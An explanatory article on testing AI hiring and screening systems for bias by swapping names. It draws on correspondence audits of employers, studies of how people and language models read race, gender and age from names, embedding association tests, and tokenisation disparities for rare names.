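# Testing AI Systems for Bias with Names, and How Name Effects Reach Hiring and Access Decisions

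## Names, discrimination tests and automated CV screening: the background

A name-swap test checks an artificial intelligence (AI) system for bias. The tester gives the system two copies of a document that differ only in the name of the person described, then compares the outputs. Testers often use this method on software that screens job applications, but it would also work with loan requests or patient records.

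Suppose a screening program scores a CV at 82 out of 100 when the name at the top is Emily Walsh and at 78 when it is Lakisha Washington, with the same schooling, jobs and skills in both versions. The program may discriminate against Black women, but two scores are not enough to establish that. Emily Walsh's CV might get a 78 on a second run, and CVs with other names that Americans associate with Black women might score higher than Emily Walsh's. And if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 70, both applicants get an interview despite the four-point difference.

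Emily and Lakisha are group-coded names, meaning that readers strongly associate each with a particular gender and race, whatever the bearer's identity. A name is one kind of cue, which is anything in a text or image that lets someone guess group membership. Other cues include pronouns, photographs, dialect and club memberships. Economists were swapping names on CVs to test human employers long before anyone tried it on a language model. People now use the design of those experiments to test AI systems, and compare the results with the figures for human employers.

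### Two experiments on American employers

Ordinary labour statistics do not reliably show whether employers treat equally good applicants differently, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. In a correspondence audit, researchers avoid this problem by sending real employers fictitious applications that are matched except for a cue, usually the name, and counting the replies. Because the researchers assign names to CVs at random, a difference in replies that is too large to be due to chance must come from the names.

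For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative support, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago during 2001 and 2002. They took real CVs from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and adapted each CV for the other city by substituting local schools and employers. They then sorted the CVs into a stronger and a weaker group. For most advertisements, they sent two CVs from each group, randomly assigning an African-American-sounding name to one strong and one weak CV and White-sounding names to the other two.

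To choose the names, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979 for first names far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, thirty for each name, what race they would expect the bearer to be. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records, because many respondents did not identify them as African-American names.

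Of the CVs with White names, 9.65% received a callback for an interview, compared with 6.45% of those with African-American names. The callback gap, the difference between the two groups' rates in percentage points, was 3.20 points. Applicants with White names could expect about one callback per ten applications, and those with African-American names about one per fifteen. The researchers estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience. A better CV also helped more under a White name. The callback rate for White names rose from 8.50% for weak CVs to 10.79% for strong ones, while the rate for African-American names rose from 6.19% to 6.70%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

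Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits. Their study measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, and it covered only jobs advertised in newspapers. The CVs suggested race without stating it, so some employers may not have noticed, and many African Americans do not have distinctively African American names. The names might also have signalled social class. To check, the researchers looked up what share of mothers of babies with each name had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class, names with better-educated mothers should have had higher callback rates within each race and sex. Their rates were slightly lower, but none of these correlations was statistically significant, and with about 70 CVs for each male name and 200 for each female name, the check was not strong.

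The second experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), was far larger. The researchers sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level vacancies at 108 of the largest American companies. They applied through the companies' own hiring websites between late 2019 and spring 2021, with a break of several months for the pandemic. They aimed for 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, so that no single manager or town could account for a company's result. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one Black and one White name in each pair. The names came from the 2004 list and from a North Carolina database of speeding tickets, and the researchers counted a name as distinctive only if more than 90% of its bearers were of one race. They measured whether the employer tried to contact the applicant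 within 30 days.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The raw gap is 2.0 points when calculated from the unrounded rates, and the researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for the applicants' other characteristics, is 2.1 points. Later papers sometimes give other figures. For example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) quotes 1.6 points for the same experiment. The original article's 2.1 points is the figure to use as a human baseline.

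Gaps expressed as percentages cause more confusion than gaps in percentage points. The 2004 gap is often described as 50%, because 3.20 points is about half of the Black callback rate of 6.45%. The 2022 gap is 9% of the Black contact rate, or 8.2% of the White rate, which is the figure the research centre J-PAL uses in its summary. As a percentage of the Black rate, discrimination seems to have shrunk by about four-fifths, but in percentage points it shrank by only about a third. Much of the discrepancy comes from the higher overall contact rate in the second experiment. That experiment also sampled different employers and jobs, so neither comparison is a clean measure of change over time.

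Kline and colleagues sent enough applications to each company to examine which companies were responsible for the gap. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method that kept the expected share of wrongly identified companies to no more than 5%. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), a follow-up that named the companies, estimated an average gap of 24% among the firms with the worst grade and 3% among those with the best.

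Averaged over all companies, applicants with male and female names had almost exactly the same chance of contact. But the gender gap varied more across companies than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points against 1.9. Some companies favoured men, and others, especially clothing retailers, favoured women. Applicants over 40 faced a small penalty of 0.6 percentage points, but the applications signalled age through the date of high-school graduation, not the name.

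The larger experiment also gives stronger evidence that the gap is a response to race rather than to particular names being unusual. Within each combination of race and sex, Kline and colleagues found no reliable difference in contact rates between first names. When they later estimated a contact rate for every first name, the rates clustered around two values, one for Black names and one for White.

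In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications that they had sent in 2016 and 2017 on behalf of fictitious new graduates. Black men faced a gap of 5.1 points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative support. The researchers argue that gaps are wider where employers rely on subjective judgement than where they can check applicants against fixed criteria. To test this, they randomly added credentials such as programming and data-analysis skills to CVs. The credentials roughly closed the gap between White men and everyone else in jobs with more structured screening, but had no effect on it in jobs that leave more to judgement. The researchers randomised the credentials but not the type of job, so other differences between the jobs could explain part of this contrast.

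Vendors have long promised that software would make screening more uniform. In the 2022 experiment, 83 of the 108 companies ran their applications through an outside provider's system. Racial gaps varied little between providers, and Kline and colleagues concluded that screening algorithms probably did not explain why some companies discriminated more than others. They sent their applications before language models became common in hiring, so that conclusion does not apply to the newer tools.

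### How a language model screens CVs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, a stage called post-training. The finished model accepts almost any text, including a job advertisement followed by a CV and a request for an opinion. Unless other software removes the candidate's name first, the model receives it as a few tokens among a thousand or so. The output can depend on any of those tokens, so a name can affect it even if nobody wrote a rule about names.

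There are three main ways to put such a model to work on CVs.

**Matching by similarity.** A model converts the job advertisement and each CV into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The software then compares the two lists, usually by cosine similarity. For a job embedding *j* and a CV embedding *c* this is

cos(*j*, *c*) = (*j* · *c*) / (‖*j*‖ ‖*c*‖),

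the product of the two lists, entry by entry and summed, divided by the product of their lengths. A value near 1 means that the two point in nearly the same direction. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, who work mostly at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, treat this as the core of modern matching systems. It is cheap enough to rank tens of thousands of CVs, but it gives no reasons.

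A model that **scores CVs one at a time** receives one CV and one job description and returns a judgment. In their tests, Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer with one word, yes or no, on whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Other systems ask for a grade. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a screening system that employers can run on their own computers, gives the model representative CVs as examples, then has it judge new ones. Recruiters can consult the result when deciding whom to advance.

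In **side-by-side ranking**, the model receives several CVs together and puts them in order. *ConFit v3* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with the first method, because language models are too expensive to run on every CV in a large pool. An embedding search picks the 20 best matches. The language model then orders a few CVs at the bottom of that list, then an overlapping group a few places higher, and so on to the top. Going through the whole list twice gave clearly better rankings than going through it once. A candidate's place depends on who else is in the group, so changing the name on one CV can move other candidates too.

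These tools are in commercial use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited several suppliers, and its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* (2024) lists scoring skills from CVs and written applications among their products' functions. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026), a second ICO report in March 2026 found significant gaps in how employers oversee automated hiring decisions.

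### From a name to an unequal decision

The worry about names and AI screening is really an argument with several steps. Written out, it has five premises:

1. A name carries information about the group to which its bearer probably belongs.
2. Language models pick up that information.
3. The information changes their judgement of otherwise identical content.
4. The change survives into the actual decision, such as who gets an interview.
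5. The changed decisions disadvantage a group, instead of cancelling out.

Each of these premises can fail while the others hold. In the experiments on human employers, the first failed for the names Maurice and Jerome, at least among the people questioned in Chicago, because too few of them recognised the names' statistical link with a group. The second would fail if an employer never looked at the name. It certainly holds for some AI tools, because suppliers designed them to use names. The ICO (2024) found products that inferred gender and ethnicity from candidates' names instead of asking for the information.

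A model could infer a person's group from a name without using it in a decision. When asked, it could identify Lakisha Washington as probably a Black woman, and still give her CV the same score as Emily Walsh's. A score might also change without any such inference, because a name is rare or oddly spelled. The third premise would then seem to hold for a reason that has nothing to do with gender or race.

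The fourth premise depends on where the employer sets the threshold. In the 2004 experiment, 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for any of the fictitious applicants, so any opinion those employers had of the names made no difference to who was called. In the example of Emily and Lakisha, the four points change the outcome if the threshold is 80 but not if it is 70. Yashwant and colleagues separate the last three premises in much the same way for matching software, asking whether a cue shifts a candidate's score or rank, whether it changes who makes the shortlist, and whether the shifts fall mainly on particular groups.

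Directional bias, a systematic advantage for one group over another, differs from symmetric instability, in which judgements change with the name but favour no group on average. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared how employers treated the applicants for each advertisement, and found that employers favoured the White applicants in 8.4% of cases and the African-American applicants in 3.5%. Some imbalance within a single set of four CVs is expected by chance, but the difference between these two percentages points to discrimination.

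A claim that biases cancel out should also state the population it covers. The gender effects that Kline and colleagues found cancel out across 108 companies, but a woman applying to one of the companies that prefer men is still at a disadvantage. If many employers bought the same screening model, they would share its bias, so it would not cancel out across them in the same way. A model may also favour a different group than human employers do. Of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested, only the oldest favoured White names.

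## What a name reveals, compared with a pronoun, a photograph or a stated group

A name indicates its bearer's group only with some probability, since some people named Emily are Black and some named Lakisha are White. That probability depends on how much more common the name is inside the group than outside it, and on how large the group is.

### A name as evidence

As an invented example, suppose a group makes up 13% of a population of one million. A certain name is held by 60 in every 10,000 members of the group and 2 in every 10,000 other people. Then 780 of the group's 130,000 members have the name, as do 174 of the other 870,000 people. Of the 954 people with the name, about 82% belong to the group.

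The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Writing *G* for membership of the group and *N* for having the name,

P(*G* | *N*) = P(*N* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*N* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*N* | not *G*) P(not *G*)]

= (0.006 × 0.13) / (0.006 × 0.13 + 0.0002 × 0.87) ≈ 0.82.

Although the name is 30 times as common inside the group as outside, almost one bearer in five is an outsider because outsiders are so much more numerous. A bearer of the same name would have a 38% chance of belonging to the group in a town where it makes up only 2% of the population, and a 97% chance where it makes up half. Crabtree and Chykina (2018) make the same point about real surnames in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies*, noting that the probability that someone belongs to a race depends on who lives nearby as well as on the surname.

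A reader learns almost nothing from the absence of the name, since 9,940 in every 10,000 members of the group do not have it either. Distinctive names are also a minority in real birth records. Of the Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012, only 18.9% had a first name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did (Gaddis, 2017, *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*). An experiment that uses only such names does not show how the other four-fifths would be treated. Even the well-known examples are less distinctive than their reputation suggests. About 84% of the Latoyas in those records had Black mothers, but only 61% of the Leroys and 56% of the Keishas did.

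### Surnames and ages

A surname adds a second piece of evidence. If the surname in the invented example were five times as common inside the group as outside it, the probability would rise from 82% to about 96%, assuming first names and surnames are independent within each population.

In the 2000 census figures that Gaddis used, 89.9% of Americans called Washington were Black and 95.9% of those called Walsh were White. Washington is unusual, though, because only nine of the thousand most common surnames belonged mostly to Black people. Among people called Jackson, a much more common name, 53% were Black and 42% were White. Surnames are far better evidence of Hispanic origin. About 94% of people called Hernandez or Gonzalez were Hispanic, and both names were among the 25 most common.

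A surname can also suggest a smaller group within a race. The Journal's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the U.S* lists Pierre and Mohamed beside Washington, Jefferson and Booker as typical surnames of Black Americans in the 2020 census. Pierre is common among people of Haitian descent and Mohamed among Somalis, so either might suggest an immigrant background as well as a race.

Anyone can look these proportions up. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers 156,621 surnames and 53,615 first names, and is the first such release since 1990 to include first names. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) provides an even larger set, compiled from the voter files of six Southern states, where people report their own race when they register. Researchers and regulators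 use tables like these to estimate the race of real applicants.

First names also go in and out of fashion, which makes them evidence of age. Silver and McCann (2014), in *How to Tell Someone's Age When All You Know Is Their Name*, took the number of American babies given a name in each year and multiplied it by the share of people born that year who were still alive. This gives the age distribution of living people with that name. Adjusting for deaths matters a great deal for old names. More boys were named Joseph in 1914 than in any other year, about 39,000, but only about 130 of them were alive in January 2014.

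Some names narrow down a person's age. Half of all living Brittanys were between 19 and 25 at the time of that calculation, so those women are now in their thirties. Joseph has never gone out of fashion, so it reveals little about age. The middle half of living Josephs were between 21 and 56. For Violet, the median age is a poor guess. It was 47, but only about 4% of Violets were within five years of that age, because the name had been popular long ago and had recently come back.

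The underlying records come from applications for Social Security cards and cover only births in the United States, according to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*. They therefore omit immigrants and the many people born before 1937 who never applied for a card.

### What people read into a name

A test of discrimination depends on what the reader of an application infers from a name, which can differ from what birth and census records show about who has it. Gaddis found that fewer than one in five earlier studies with racially distinctive names had checked beforehand how people perceived those names.

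Gaddis surveyed 7,881 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent saw 20 first names and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each, or "none". Gaddis randomly varied whether a surname followed, and which kind. Respondents identified Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time without a surname, 82.5% with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically White one. They recognised White first names more often, 87.3% of the time without a surname.

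The rates varied greatly by name. When the first names were paired with a Black surname, more than 95% of respondents read DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65% did so for Bria, Sade and Kaylah. Much of the difference followed the education of the mothers who choose each name. Respondents recognised 91.8% of the Black names most typical of less-educated mothers, but only 59.5% of those most typical of well-educated mothers, such as Nia and Malia. This makes it hard to choose names for a test, because those that convey race most clearly also tend to be the most strongly associated with poverty.

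*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) measured these other associations directly. In five surveys, 11,530 people gave their impressions of 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. Respondents assumed that people with White and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic names. Even when one survey stated the person's education, respondents placed a Black-named graduate of a state university in a lower social class than a White-named one. A much smaller gap remained for graduates of Ivy League universities.

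Names can also suggest foreignness. In three of these surveys, respondents were asked about citizenship as well, and they were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to think someone was an American citizen if the person had a Hispanic name rather than a White one. They were more likely to think someone was a citizen if the person had an English first name and an Asian surname than if both names were Asian.

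In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics and found wide differences even among names associated with the same race and gender. Replacing one Black woman's name with another can therefore also change a reader's impression.

First names also suggest age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 people to imagine the bearers of 228 first names. Their average guesses ranged from 16 for Cayden to 66 for Deloris. The guesses often differed from the ages that birth records imply, mostly because people guessed too young for old names. Respondents imagined Emily and Lakisha at almost the same age, about 32. But they put Greg at 39 and Jamal at 30, so an employer who preferred Greg might have been responding partly to the nine-year difference in perceived age. Older-sounding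 names also tended to sound White. Leroy was the only name that people read as clearly Black and over 40. A tester who wants to represent an older Black applicant will therefore usually need something besides a first name, such as a graduation date.

The names Johfre tested conveyed only a little about class, which conflicts with the results of Crabtree and colleagues. She measured class by asking how much education the person's parents had, and she did not choose names to vary in class. The five surveys covered more names and asked about class in several ways, so they are better evidence on this question. Whether class explains the racial gaps in experiments is a separate question.

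### Pronouns, photographs, labels and dialect

A pronoun conveys less than a name. "She" indicates a person's gender but not their race, age or class. Pronouns are also rare in CVs, where applicants leave out the subject and write "managed a team of six". They are more likely to appear in reference letters, interview notes and the "she/her" line that some applicants put under their names.

A photograph conveys more than a name, showing apparent gender, skin colour, age, weight, clothes and looks all at once. Crabtree and colleagues warn that photographs, voices and videos may convey even more unintended information than names do. Text-only screening software doesn't receive photographs, and applicants in many countries, including the United States and Britain, normally don't include one.

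An explicit label, such as "the applicant is a Black woman", is the clearest possible cue and changes almost nothing else. But applicants seldom write this on a CV, and employers who collect the information generally use a separate form. The closest equivalent on an ordinary CV is an entry such as membership of the National Society of Black Engineers. A label can also make the purpose of a test obvious, so the answers may not show how a system behaves when race is only implied.

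Dialect differs from the other cues because it changes the wording of the text. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has its own grammar, as in "I been having tremors for a week". Not all Black Americans speak it, and some of its speakers are not Black. CVs are written in standard English, so dialect is more likely to matter in a chat with a recruiting bot or the transcript of a recorded interview.

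Of Johfre's 228 names, only six, including Pat, Presley and Jalen, seemed about equally likely to belong to a man or a woman. A pronoun would make the person's gender clear, but even these names can be evidence of age. Respondents imagined Jalen at about 22 and Pat at about 49.

Whether a name reveals gender also depends on who is reading it. According to *What's in a Name?*, a post about software that guesses demographics from names, such programs get gender wrong more often for Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean people than for Indian or Japanese people. Some names no longer indicate gender when written in the Roman alphabet.

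**A surname changed at marriage** can change what readers infer about the same person. If Emily Walsh marries and becomes Emily Hernandez, many readers will revise their guess about her ethnicity, even though her photograph and pronouns would be the same as before. When Gaddis put Hispanic surnames after White first names, only 17.8% of answers identified the person as White.

An **initial** in place of a first name, as in "L. Washington," hides the applicant's gender and most of the evidence about age, but the surname still strongly suggests that the applicant is Black. Birth records don't help interpret a bare initial because they include only given names of at least two characters, according to *Beyond the top 1000 names*, an archived Social Security Administration page.

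Photographs become relevant again when a model can read images, because an employer who gives it a scanned CV also gives it any portrait on the page. If a tester changes only the name on such a CV from Emily to Lakisha, the portrait still shows Emily, and the result will depend on how the model handles the mismatch.

### Whether language models read race from names

All these surveys measured what people notice. A language model might miss some of that, or detect more. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of cues, using 14.8 million prompts.

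In the prompts, users described symptoms and asked whether to see a doctor, described a job offer and asked what salary to request, or described a dispute and asked whether the other party was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender. The models had to reply with yes, no or a number.

The researchers then added one of four types of cue:

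- **First names.** A note before the question gave the user's name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three lists: one by Rosenman and colleagues, one by Elder and Hayes, and one that Konstantinos Tzioumis published in 2018. Each list supplied 50 names for every combination of race (Black or White) and gender.
- **Dialect.** A model translated the question into AAVE, and a native speaker checked all 546 components from which the researchers assembled the translated questions.
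- **Conversation history.** An earlier exchange between an AI system and a real Black or White American came before the question.
- **Explicit labels.** A note described the user, for example as a Black male.

The three models were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, two small models that anyone can download, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. In a separate step, the researchers showed each model the same prompts and told it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which each model classified the user as Black.

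| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names (Rosenman and colleagues) | 11.2 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Names (Elder and Hayes) | 4.7 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Names (Tzioumis) | 4.7 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| Conversation history (two datasets) | 0.1 and 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The models almost always identified a stated race, although OLMo sometimes failed to. They usually failed to infer race from a name. Without any cue, Llama and OLMo identified nearly every user as White, while GPT-5.2 tended to answer "unknown".

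The advice itself showed a similar pattern. For every question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much adding a cue changed the model's answer. They then checked whether the Black and White versions of the cue changed answers to the same questions in the same direction and by similar amounts. The correlation between the two sets of changes was about 0.99 for names and about 0.89 for explicit labels, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding a name did change the answers, but Black and White names changed them in nearly the same way.

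The correlation could be high even with a constant gap, for example if every Black name lowered the suggested salary by the same amount. So the researchers also divided the average result for Black users by the average for White users. With names, these ratios were mostly close to 1.

Other cues gave different ratios, and sometimes opposite conclusions. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, one cue indicated an advantage for Black users and another an advantage for White users, with a difference too large to attribute to chance. Reversals between men and women also appeared in eight of the nine. A test using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32.4% of the time. Dialect and conversation history caused most of these disagreements, and names rarely did.

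The reversals are frequent but mostly small. For legal questions put to GPT-5.2, the ratio ranged from 0.96 with one cue to 1.02 with another. With millions of prompts, even differences of a percent or two are statistically reliable. When the researchers repeated a sample of the GPT-5.2 prompts five times, the averages varied at most a fifth as much from run to run as from cue to cue, so the differences between cues were not just random variation between runs.

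These results challenge the assumption that language models pick up the group information in names. If a model gives Emily and Lakisha the same score because it never connected either name with a race, the equal scores don't show how it would treat someone whose race it did infer. In seven of the nine combinations, the advice varied with the race the model inferred, and it varied more with that than with the race the researchers had intended to convey. For instance, GPT-5.2 suggested a salary about $1,240 higher when it inferred that a user was Black than when it inferred that the user was White. These differences are only correlations, because the researchers could not randomly assign the model's inferences.

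A model can also respond to a cue without making such a guess. OLMo never classified a dialect speaker as Black, but its answers changed more between standard English and dialect than the other two models' answers did. It was presumably reacting to the wording.

The low recognition rates for names may understate what models can infer from them. The instructions listed phrasing, cultural references and health concerns as things to consider, but did not mention names. The models also received no surnames, although surnames helped Gaddis's respondents considerably. Some of the "Black" names were poor evidence of race. The Elder and Hayes list includes Jackson, Naomi and Wanda, which many White Americans have, so "White" may often have been the sensible answer. GPT-5.2 did much better with the list by Rosenman and colleagues, which contains rarer names such as Jamarcus and Laquanda.

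Llama's answers also suggest that it had learned some association between names and race, even though it usually answered "White" for both groups. The accuracy figures that Tonneau and colleagues report imply that Llama classified about 11% of users with Black names from the Rosenman list as Black, but fewer than 2% of users with White names. The researchers caution that a model's stated guess is not direct evidence of what it represents internally.

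The study therefore weakens the premise when a model sees only a first name in a note about the user, but it does not establish what happens when a model reads a CV headed "Lakisha Washington". The study recommends checking how strongly a model associates a cue with a group before drawing conclusions from a test. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped the names Maurice and Jerome after a similar check on people, but both are on the Elder and Hayes list that Tonneau and colleagues used.

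## How a language model comes to link names with groups

A language model can learn to link a name with a group from its training text, without anyone telling it which names belong to which group. Any such link lies in the numbers the model uses to represent the name, regardless of how it answers when asked about someone's race.

### How a name gets its numbers

Before training, developers fix a list of tokens and give each one an embedding, which is a list of numbers that starts out random. Training then repeats the same steps an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text, looks up the embedding of each token, and passes the embeddings through a series of layers. In each layer, every token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. The model uses the last token's list after the final layer to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The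 training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then slightly changes the model's numbers, including the embeddings, to make that token more probable.

Suppose the training text is "Emily said that she". To make "she" more probable than "he" after "Emily said that", the training program has to adjust the embedding of Emily or the layers that process it. Sentences about Hannah and Lakisha lead to the same adjustment, so the three names come to resemble each other in one respect and to differ from Greg and Jamal. Text usually gives weaker evidence of race and age. A name common among Black Americans will tend to appear more often near the surname Washington or the name of a historically Black university. Deloris is more likely than Cayden to appear in a sentence about grandchildren. Names that occur in similar contexts help to predict similar words,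 so they end up with similar embeddings.

The lists of numbers that the layers produce are called activations. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, but its activations depend on the surrounding text. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a name on the top line of a CV contain nothing about the jobs listed below it. The name can still affect the model's answer, because the activations at every later token, including the last one before the answer, can depend on it.

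### The word-embedding association test

Researchers first measured these links in older models that give each word one fixed embedding, based on the words that occur near it. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) examined a set of these embeddings, GloVe, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which appeared in *Science* in 2017. The set was trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and represented each word by 300 numbers.

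The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. People tend to respond faster when a key combines categories that they associate with each other, such as flowers and pleasant words. An embedding has no reaction time, so Caliskan and colleagues used cosine similarity instead. For a name *w*, a set *A* of pleasant words and a set *B* of unpleasant words, the association score is

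s(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*.

A positive score means that the name lies closer to the pleasant words. To compare two sets of names, *X* and *Y*, the test adds up the scores in each set and subtracts one total from the other:

s(*X*, *Y*, *A*, *B*) = Σ s(*x*, *A*, *B*) − Σ s(*y*, *A*, *B*).

Here is an example with invented similarities. The pleasant words are "joy" and "love", and the unpleasant words are "agony" and "awful".

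| Name | Mean similarity to pleasant words | Mean similarity to unpleasant words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Greg | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lakisha | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Jamal | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The White names total 0.40 and the Black names total 0, so the test statistic is 0.40. The name Jamal is slightly closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but the test still registers a bias because it measures only the difference between the totals for the two sets of names.

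The effect size divides the difference between the two average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. Here it is (0.20 − 0) / 0.127, or about 1.6, where the largest possible value is 2. To check whether this result could be due to chance, the test recalculates the statistic for every possible way of dividing the same names into two equal sets. With four names, there are six. The actual division gives the highest value of the six, but that would happen one time in six by chance, so a real test needs more names.

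In one test, Caliskan and colleagues used eight male names, such as John and Greg, and eight female names, such as Amy and Lisa. The female names were closer to family words and the male names to career words, with an effect size of 1.81. The same comparison had an effect size of 0.72 in tests on people, but the two numbers are not comparable because one describes variation among words and the other variation among people. European-American names had more pleasant associations than African-American names, including when the names came from the 2004 hiring experiment.

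The embeddings also contained accurate information. For 50 names that both men and women have, such as Kelly, Taylor and Jordan, the researchers scored how close each name was to female words. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women. A program that learns from word patterns picks up both facts and prejudices about a name by the same process.

Word frequency is a serious alternative explanation for the racial result. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) ran the association test on Twitter posts from 214 American metropolitan areas. Areas whose posts scored as more anti-Black also had more anti-Black results on the human version of the test, with a correlation of 0.23. Once the researchers accounted for how often Black names appeared in the posts, the association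 fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Writers use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words. A rare name can therefore end up closer to "agony" than to "joy" even if nobody wrote anything unpleasant about people with that name.

That study explains differences between regions, so it does not prove that rarity produced the whole racial gap in GloVe. But a gap in pleasantness is evidence of prejudice in the text only if the names are about equally common. The career test is less vulnerable to this problem because John and Amy are both familiar names.

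The original test is harder to apply to language models because they produce a different list of numbers for a name in every sentence and at every layer. A tester has to choose a sentence and a layer, and the choice of words also matters. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) tested several early models with the sentence "This person's name is" followed by a name. In BERT, a widely used model from 2018, rarer minority names had less pleasant associations with lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and the correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49. The correlation disappeared with lists of eight words. Companies also keep the internal numbers of their commercial models private, so most outside testers can examine only the models' answers.

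### Rare names and split names

Some differences in how models process names arise because some names are rare in the training text and models often split rare names into pieces. These differences need not come from stereotypes.

Wolfe and Caliskan counted 3,757 American first names in copies or reconstructions of the text used to train four models. In English Wikipedia, the median name typical of White men appeared 28,455 times, while the median name typical of Black women appeared 1,566 times. A tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. BERT's tokeniser kept 62% of the names typical of White men whole, but 8% of those typical of Black women.

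To study how a name's rarity affects a model's activations, Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit comments that mentioned someone called Taylor and substituted each of the other names in turn. The activations of rare names varied less from comment to comment than those of common names, which means they contained less information from the rest of the sentence. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the model had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts in which it had seen them. Part of their evidence was a comparison between layers, but in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022), Wolfe reported a coding error in that comparison and could no longer show that it depended on a name's frequency. The erratum does not affect the finding that rare names vary less with context.

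In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more strongly the model associated it with family rather than career. More exposure to a name in training therefore does not necessarily make a model's representation of it fairer.

Black names are more often rare and more often split into several tokens, so a tester has to separate these properties from race. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, did so with 686 names and multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the correct answer never depended on the name. For each name, they recorded which words in a wrong answer tended to mislead BERT, such as "violent" for Nichelle. They then tested whether a simple sorting rule could use these error patterns to tell which of two groups a name belonged to. If the groups did not differ, the rule would be right about half the time. It was right nearly every time for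 most pairs of groups, whether the groups differed only in race or only in the number of tokens. Race and token length therefore each had a separate effect. The pattern was weaker in two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split names differently from BERT. They split Nancy into "N" and "ancy", for example.

All of these are small models from before the current generation, but newer tokenisers also split names unequally. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register through 12 of them. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear link to one group, 64.8% of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 12.1% of Black women's. Frequency and length explain only part of the disparity. After the researchers adjusted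 for both, the odds of a Black name being a single token were 0.42 times those of a White name.

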